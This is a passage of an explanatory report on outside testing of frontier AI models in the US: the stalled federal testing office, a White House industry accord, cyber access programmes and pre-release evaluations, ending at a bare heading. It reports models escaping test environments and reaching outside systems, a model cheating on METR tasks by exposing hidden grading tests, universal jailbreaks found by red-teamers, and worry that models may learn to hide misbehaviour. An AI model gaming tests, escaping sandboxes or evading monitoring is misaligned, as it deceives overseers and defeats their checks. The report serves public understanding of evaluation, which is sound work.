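# Private testing of frontier AI models as a substitute for government evaluation

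## How US government testing of AI models stalled, and what companies promised instead

Private testing of frontier AI models is the examination of the most capable AI systems by people outside both the government and the company that built them. Research non-profits, security firms and auditors do this work, as do individual experts invited by the developer. In the United States, private testing ran for some years alongside testing by a small federal office. During 2026 that office stopped publishing its results and lost its director, and in September six companies signed an agreement with President Donald Trump to police themselves and hire outside auditors.

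### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark" because a model belongs to the frontier only while it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models. As the frontier moves, each release needs new, often harder tests because the old ones have become too easy.

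An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a model to do. For example, a tester might put a model in a copy of a company's computer network, measure how far it gets and how often, and compare the results with those of an earlier model or a human specialist. *Red-teaming* is a search for weaknesses in which the tester tries to make the model or its safeguards fail, for example by rewording a forbidden request until one version works. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts is only weak evidence that there are none, since a more patient attacker may still find one.

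An *audit* checks a company's controls and claims against stated criteria. For example, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests that its own policy calls for, or whether an alarm reaches somebody with the power to act on it, without measuring a model. Financial audits work in much the same way, with an outsider reading a company's confidential books and publishing an opinion that investors rely on. Most of what the public learns about a model's tests comes from its *system card*, a document that the developer writes and publishes with the model to report its tests and risks.

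Governments began testing models before release because some abilities are dangerous to release before anyone has studied them. A model that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or help a criminal break in, and knowledge of biology can help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants a weapon. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke compares this work to car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI testing in the United States has no similar legal basis. Government testers also can't buy a model before its release. It exists only on its developer's machines, and they can test it only if the developer agrees.

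### The federal testing office

The American programme grew out of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The White House brought together the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 and published a list of commitments in July. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced eight more signatories that September. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the commitments included internal and external security testing and progress on sharing information.

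President Joe Biden's administration also created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and standards. The institute's early work, listed in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), included guidelines for developers on preventing misuse of increasingly capable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to limited safety testing of their advanced models, and these agreements were also voluntary.

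Trump returned to office in 2025 after vowing to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and one expert FedScoop interviewed expected safety to become a lower priority. The institute survived and kept its relationships with the developers, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had strong technical staff for its size, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

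CAISI's troubles had already started in April, when the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Officials gave the same explanation to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

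In May the office briefly seemed to be growing. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. The agreements came amid alarm over models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, but officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. By the end of the month, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The department did not explain why, but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and neither the Journal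 nor Transformer reports that any of the three companies withdrew.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The White House was meanwhile writing an executive order on the same subject. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but called off the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. It told federal agencies to ask AI companies for early access to their models and called for a voluntary framework to govern that access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the main concession to industry was cutting the period for government review before release from 90 days to 30.

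The following week CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop while the administration put the order into effect. The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. A national-security memorandum from the same period names security officials in its section on AI threats but doesn't mention CAISI there. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing would slow deployment, whoever ran it.

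OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, sided with the office and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Analysts told the Journal that developers might fear security officials who could judge a model risky and hold it back, whereas CAISI is a civilian office with no power to block a model. Its civilian status also mattered to outsiders, because CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. The same analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

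White House officials worked on the framework in private over the summer. On 4 August they discussed it with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) found no plan to make the details public. The White House completed the text that month, and CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unreleased.

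Outsiders know the terms only through leaks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a 30-day window in which a submitted model would sit in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access. If those limits cover the developer's own staff, as Fortune suspects, the framework would address a risk that most proposals miss, which is that a company can use a powerful model internally long before the public sees it. Companies that release models for anyone to download did not know whether they could submit them. Some feared losing customers to closed rivals that could claim government approval. Accounts also differ on the length of the review. SiliconANGLE reports at least 30 days, while the June order allows up to 30, and outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without a published text.

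A coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems. The groups' complaint is that when only the government and the largest companies have read a rule, no one else can tell whether a given model was reviewed or what the review involved.

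### What stopped and what continued

At the end of September the office changed its name again. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The older abbreviation is still more familiar.

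The government reportedly continued testing. Two people who know the office's current role told Transformer that it was carrying on with tests and research as before, and the Journal's sources said in June that it was still evaluating models internally. Both accounts come from unnamed people and date from around the middle of the year. Better evidence is hard to find because of the halt on publication. Without reports, outsiders can't see how many models the office tests, how thoroughly it tests them, or what it finds.

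Publication stopped, and the halt, which looked temporary in June, had lasted into November. Members of Congress began asking about it in August. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

CAISI's influence is harder to measure, partly because it was never secure. No law sets out CAISI's duties or requires anyone in the federal government or at the companies to heed its findings, so its influence depended on its expertise and on others' willingness to listen. In June, the administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models. CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days earlier, but according to Transformer it played a peripheral part in the decision. Transformer also mentions reports, however, that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards.

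Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president would bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. CAISI could gain the attention of people in power while losing some of its freedom to contradict them.

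CAISI is short of money. ABC News gives its budget as $10 million a year, which is the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 also includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI can spend over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. ABC News says the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer says almost six times. Applied to each outlet's own figure for CAISI, both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

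In late June a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most a House budget ceiling allows. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million.

### The White House accord

In the summer before the companies made their promises, OpenAI disclosed that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environments and reached outside systems over the internet. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had several times got into other organisations' real systems during tests. On 29 September Trump received a large group of technology executives at the White House, and six of them signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with him.

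Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The other three signatories were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists executives who attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft was one of the three companies in the vanished May announcement, so the accord does not cover every developer that had agreed to government testing.

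Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who traced the idea to a state dinner the week before, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched it there and then drafted it. If these reports are right, the head of one of the companies under inspection set the terms of the inspection in about a week.

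The accord calls for four "layers of controls and audits" at each company. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both reproduce its wording. The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs.

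| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
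| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external reviewers, and see that the company fixes what they find | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

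The accord promises an audit, in the sense given above, rather than a private version of CAISI's testing. CAISI measured models and, until June, published information about their capabilities and relative performance. Under the accord, each company measures capabilities as part of its own controls, and an outsider checks whether those controls work. A company could pass with a model of alarming ability, provided that its monitoring had detected the ability. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a company to hire someone who tests models directly, and some developers have separately pledged to admit evaluators to their premises, but the accord requires neither. However, according to the December statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds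 like a broader job than checking controls.

The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also neither names a common auditor nor prescribes a method of testing. The signatories will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Until they agree on them, six auditors could apply six different standards, and readers could learn little from a clean report about how one company compares with another.

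The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and its text says it may one day make sense to turn its steps into law. Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step". WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports divided opinion outside the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, and pointed out that innovation also makes models safer. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing" and cited the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers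 would reduce the risks.

The 2023 commitments, which were also voluntary and also promised outside testing, offer some evidence of how such pledges fare. A year later, MIT Technology Review found more progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity than on public reporting of what systems can do, according to FedScoop. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said outright that they would. FedScoop also doubted that the pledge alone explained the companies' progress. The same doubt applies to the accord, since its signatories already do, or had already promised, some of what it asks. On this record, the accord is most likely to produce what companies were already inclined to do, and public reporting has not been a high priority for them.

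In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance. Observers can check whether companies meet the December dates, but this is a weak test. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company whose auditor signs a contract on 31 December would keep its pledge whether the first report came in the spring or two years later.

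## Programmes that give selected outsiders early or restricted access

Months before the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun letting selected outsiders use models that the public could not use, or could use only with tighter safeguards. Such a scheme is an *access programme*. The company decides who joins and which safeguards to relax, and it can withdraw access later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are two prominent examples, both for cybersecurity.

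Outsiders can use this access for defence, which means finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems, or for evaluation. In an evaluation, they test a claim about the model, for instance that its safeguards stop a beginner from writing malware. A bank that scans its payment software with a powerful model and repairs forty bugs has made that software safer, but it hasn't tested whether a criminal could get the same help.

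### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 as a cyber-defence programme. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to organisations whose software many others rely on, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

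The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 more organisations received access, and maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

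In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. Demand far exceeded supply. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

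### The rules since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed safeguards on less powerful models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest. The terms below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

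| Tier | Who can apply | What they can do | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, confirm flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulate authorised attacks, develop exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems, such as power grids and flight software | Attack those systems with permission, research the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

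Vetting gets stricter with each tier. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found, and its staff must have passed background checks.

Anthropic tested how many attacks its safeguards stop at each level of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. ETV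 Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that 34 out of 50 is effectively the model's success rate without safeguards. This was a proper evaluation of the safeguards, but Anthropic ran it, not the programme's members.

Only the cybersecurity safeguards change. The safeguards on biology research stay in place, and every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage in the physical world.

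Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. The help page mentions no duty to report flaws to Anthropic or to publish anything, but members also accept separate programme terms. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove a member that uses the programme to serve customers without approval. Members can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as happened when the government placed export controls on Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored the model for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

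By November, the model was more widely available than the relaxed safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which is broadly available with stricter blocks. Anthropic's business customers can also scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security without joining the programme.

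### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence. Individuals verify themselves and companies request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme admitted far more people than Glasswing did at the time. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) describes an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for defensive work, which refuses fewer requests.

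OpenAI provides $10 million in credits through a grant programme, according to Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI restricts access more tightly when it can see little of what users are doing, for example when a customer's data is not retained or the customer comes through another company's platform.

The programme's application page now uses the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* invites vetted business customers and security practitioners to apply, and asks them to provide extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse and describes them as one layer on top of its other safeguards.

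### What the flaw counts measure

In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October, the partners' count for April to July was 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released at over 9,300, only about 7% of the total.

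The partners' figures come from a survey that produced only 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic may be right, but it is extrapolating from the members that answered, and those with little to report may have been less likely to answer.

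Anthropic publishes much more about its own open-source scans. On 2 November, its dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of which the outside firms had not reviewed, and had patched 629.

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared these totals with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and found that the two did not match (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 findings that the ledger marked as fixed and about 1,654 duplicates.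 The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience.

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it, so the duplicates do not disprove the 94.2% figure. The figure shows that Claude seldom invents bugs, but not how many of its reports were worth a maintainer's time. The shortage of patches is weak evidence against the model, since people have to check and repair what it finds. It does count against the programme as a means of defence, and Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

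The gap in severity ratings is probably the most useful of these results for evaluation, because it shows a specific weakness in the model's judgement. Garrity found it from published records, without special access to the model.

### Research access to usage data

Another kind of access programme gives outsiders records of how people use a model. *Grounding AI Policy* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024) urged AI companies to pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran such a pilot with a Stanford language technology laboratory, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, 2026).

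Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford asked what work people give Claude, and found that over half of the conversations involved tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Oxford asked how people feel while using Claude. METR asked how much time Claude saves programmers, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

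The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude read each one on Anthropic's servers and answered the research group's questions about it. Anthropic's software then clustered similar answers, dropped clusters that were too small, and gave the researchers descriptions and counts of the rest. This protects users but makes mistakes hard to spot. For example, if a question asks what went wrong in every conversation, Claude will find something wrong in each one. The research groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but those chats are more casual than ordinary Claude use, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the Claude conversations.

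The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes what the company controlled in practice. It picked groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on which data to share. It left out all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the answer groups in each study, and separately removed one Oxford question that it thought was badly worded.

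Anthropic shared what people had attempted in cases of misuse but cut descriptions of how they got around its safeguards. This keeps the methods from attackers, but it also withholds the information that someone evaluating the safeguards would most want.

Anthropic released the pilot's data publicly after privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in it and failed. Other researchers can so check the three groups' conclusions, but not how well Claude answered the questions. The company found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it.

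### How far access can serve as evaluation

Glasswing's members had no common test plan. Each used the model on its own code, with its own tools and for as long as it chose. Their results show that the model can find serious flaws, but they are hard to compare. Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. This is strong evidence of progress, but the browser had changed as well as the model. UK AISI, by contrast, compared models on the same two simulated attacks and reported that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both.

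Anthropic also relaxes its safeguards for members, so their experience is little evidence of how well the public version resists misuse. They are looking for software bugs and would notice biological dangers only by accident.

Anthropic's control over who gets access creates another problem. Individual researchers cannot apply for the two higher tiers, and the US government helps review applicants for the highest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, also offer Mythos through their cloud services. These are reasonable ways to choose defenders, but an evaluation needs room for people who expect the company's claim to fail, and the published rules don't reserve places for them. The free credits that Anthropic gives outside researchers suit evaluation better because they are for studying the models, but Anthropic approves those applications too.

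Without a duty to publish, a member that finds the model unreliable can stop using it, and the public hears mostly from satisfied members. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a related complaint about the May update, calling it "a big problem" that Anthropic withholds details and asks for trust. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding them, because the software industry normally keeps a flaw secret for about 90 days so that users can update before attackers learn of it. For its open-source findings, the company also publishes a digital fingerprint of each report it has sent or plans to send, which lets outsiders check later that nobody altered the details. But protecting unpatched software does not require Anthropic to withhold how many hours members spent, how often the model failed or which applicants it turned away.

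Defenders of access programmes can reply that many real users find problems that a short test misses. About 200 organisations working for months on real systems will meet situations that no test designer thought of. At one bank, for example, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is not a standard benchmark task. A growing weakness of formal tests is that models may suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in ordinary use. Real work presumably gives a model less cause for suspicion.

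Users do make discoveries, but somebody has to collect them. Each member sees only its own work, while Anthropic holds retained data from across the programme. The usage pilot could not fill this gap because it excluded API and Enterprise customers, and so left out the kind of account through which organisations use Mythos for security work. Anthropic treats evaluation as a separate job. Three outside testers, UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. At Glasswing's launch, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but six months later it moved Glasswing into a programme that it runs itself.

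## Testing and red-teaming by outside groups before release

An outside group that tests a model before release has a narrower job than a member of an access programme. It agrees with the developer on what to examine, tests the model for a few days or weeks, and reports back while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. A recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026 and to the public in July. METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, both published accounts of their tests.

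### What outside groups test

Testing a model's abilities, behaviour (such as whether it cheats or sabotages work unasked) and safeguards requires different versions of it. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biology filters and supplied a "railfree" version, which lacks the trained tendency to refuse requests. One task was to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The version meant for launch refused, while the railfree version set a new record. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it could not have measured this ability.

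After the limited release, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90%.

Outsiders can also review the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed them its methods and results over several weeks. It changed part of the experiment on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting their other recommendations. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but the reviewers depend on the developer to run the test.

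In another arrangement, OpenAI asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a model that did not refuse requests and score how much it would help a novice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outsiders can help assess both a model's abilities and its safeguards. It treats them as a complement to the company's own assessors, which the company can bring in "where appropriate".

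### From the contract to the findings

The parties first divide up the areas to be tested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR covered software work and the risk that the model could automate AI research. SecureBio covered biology, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, looked for scheming and sabotage. UK AISI tested behaviour and safeguards, and four private red-teaming groups attacked the safeguards. METR chose to focus on ability because it considers a lack of ability the main thing keeping current models from escaping human control.

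The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's standard terms also require its approval before they publish. OpenAI then supplies the model, usually over an internet connection to its own servers. According to METR, it received the following:

- the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model) and a railfree version
- the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers
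- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a programming agent
- OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk

SecureBio worked with several checkpoints and based its published results on one that OpenAI identified as representative of the launch version. This is generous access, though the testers have to trust the developer about what they are testing.

The safeguard testers had the longest documented testing period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the four private groups had more than a month, starting on 3 June. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. OpenAI showed them the reasoning of the automated monitor that decides what to block and, in real time, how its filters had classified each attempt, neither of which a real attacker would see. The groups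 reported what they found, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the groups attacked again. OpenAI fixed every problem they found before launch.

UK AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block these too, but UK AISI expects more testing to reveal similar ones. A company can therefore truthfully report that it fixed every known weakness even though a competent attacker could find another in less than a day.

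### How cheating changed METR's estimate

METR's main measurement is the *50% time horizon*. METR runs a model on a collection of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled human. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results of the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the human time at which the model's chance of success is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the figure as running time. A horizon of ten hours means the model has even odds on a job that would take a person ten hours, however long the model needs.

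GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, it hid code in a trial submission, and the code revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
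|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating runs is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

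The gap between estimates made with different methods has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first measured a time horizon of about 13 hours for the earlier GPT-5.4, and human reviewers cut this to about 6 after they found cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement.

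### What METR concluded

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors.

This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than a working test. The company being examined supplied the scores, and a trend is least reliable when a model jumps ahead of it, which is what an evaluation should catch. OpenAI's own experiments do support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only some of the hard debugging problems taken from OpenAI's research, and when it had to improve small models by further training, it often used a narrow set of strategies.

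METR also found some reassurance in the cheating, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. It credited OpenAI's monitoring and its policy of not training the model on its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. This reassurance may not last, because if the next model misbehaves less, it may have either improved or learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot show which.

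OpenAI's system card summarises METR's work in one paragraph and links to the full report. The summary accurately reports that the time horizon was not robust and that METR did not expect the model to automate AI research. OpenAI adds its own explanation for the cheating, saying that training a model to be persistent can lead it to keep going beyond the rules of a test. The summary omits METR's warning about future models and all three estimates, which ranged from 11 hours to over 270. The passage on SecureBio reports the ability scores but omits the 66% refusal rate.

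### Why the results are hard to rely on

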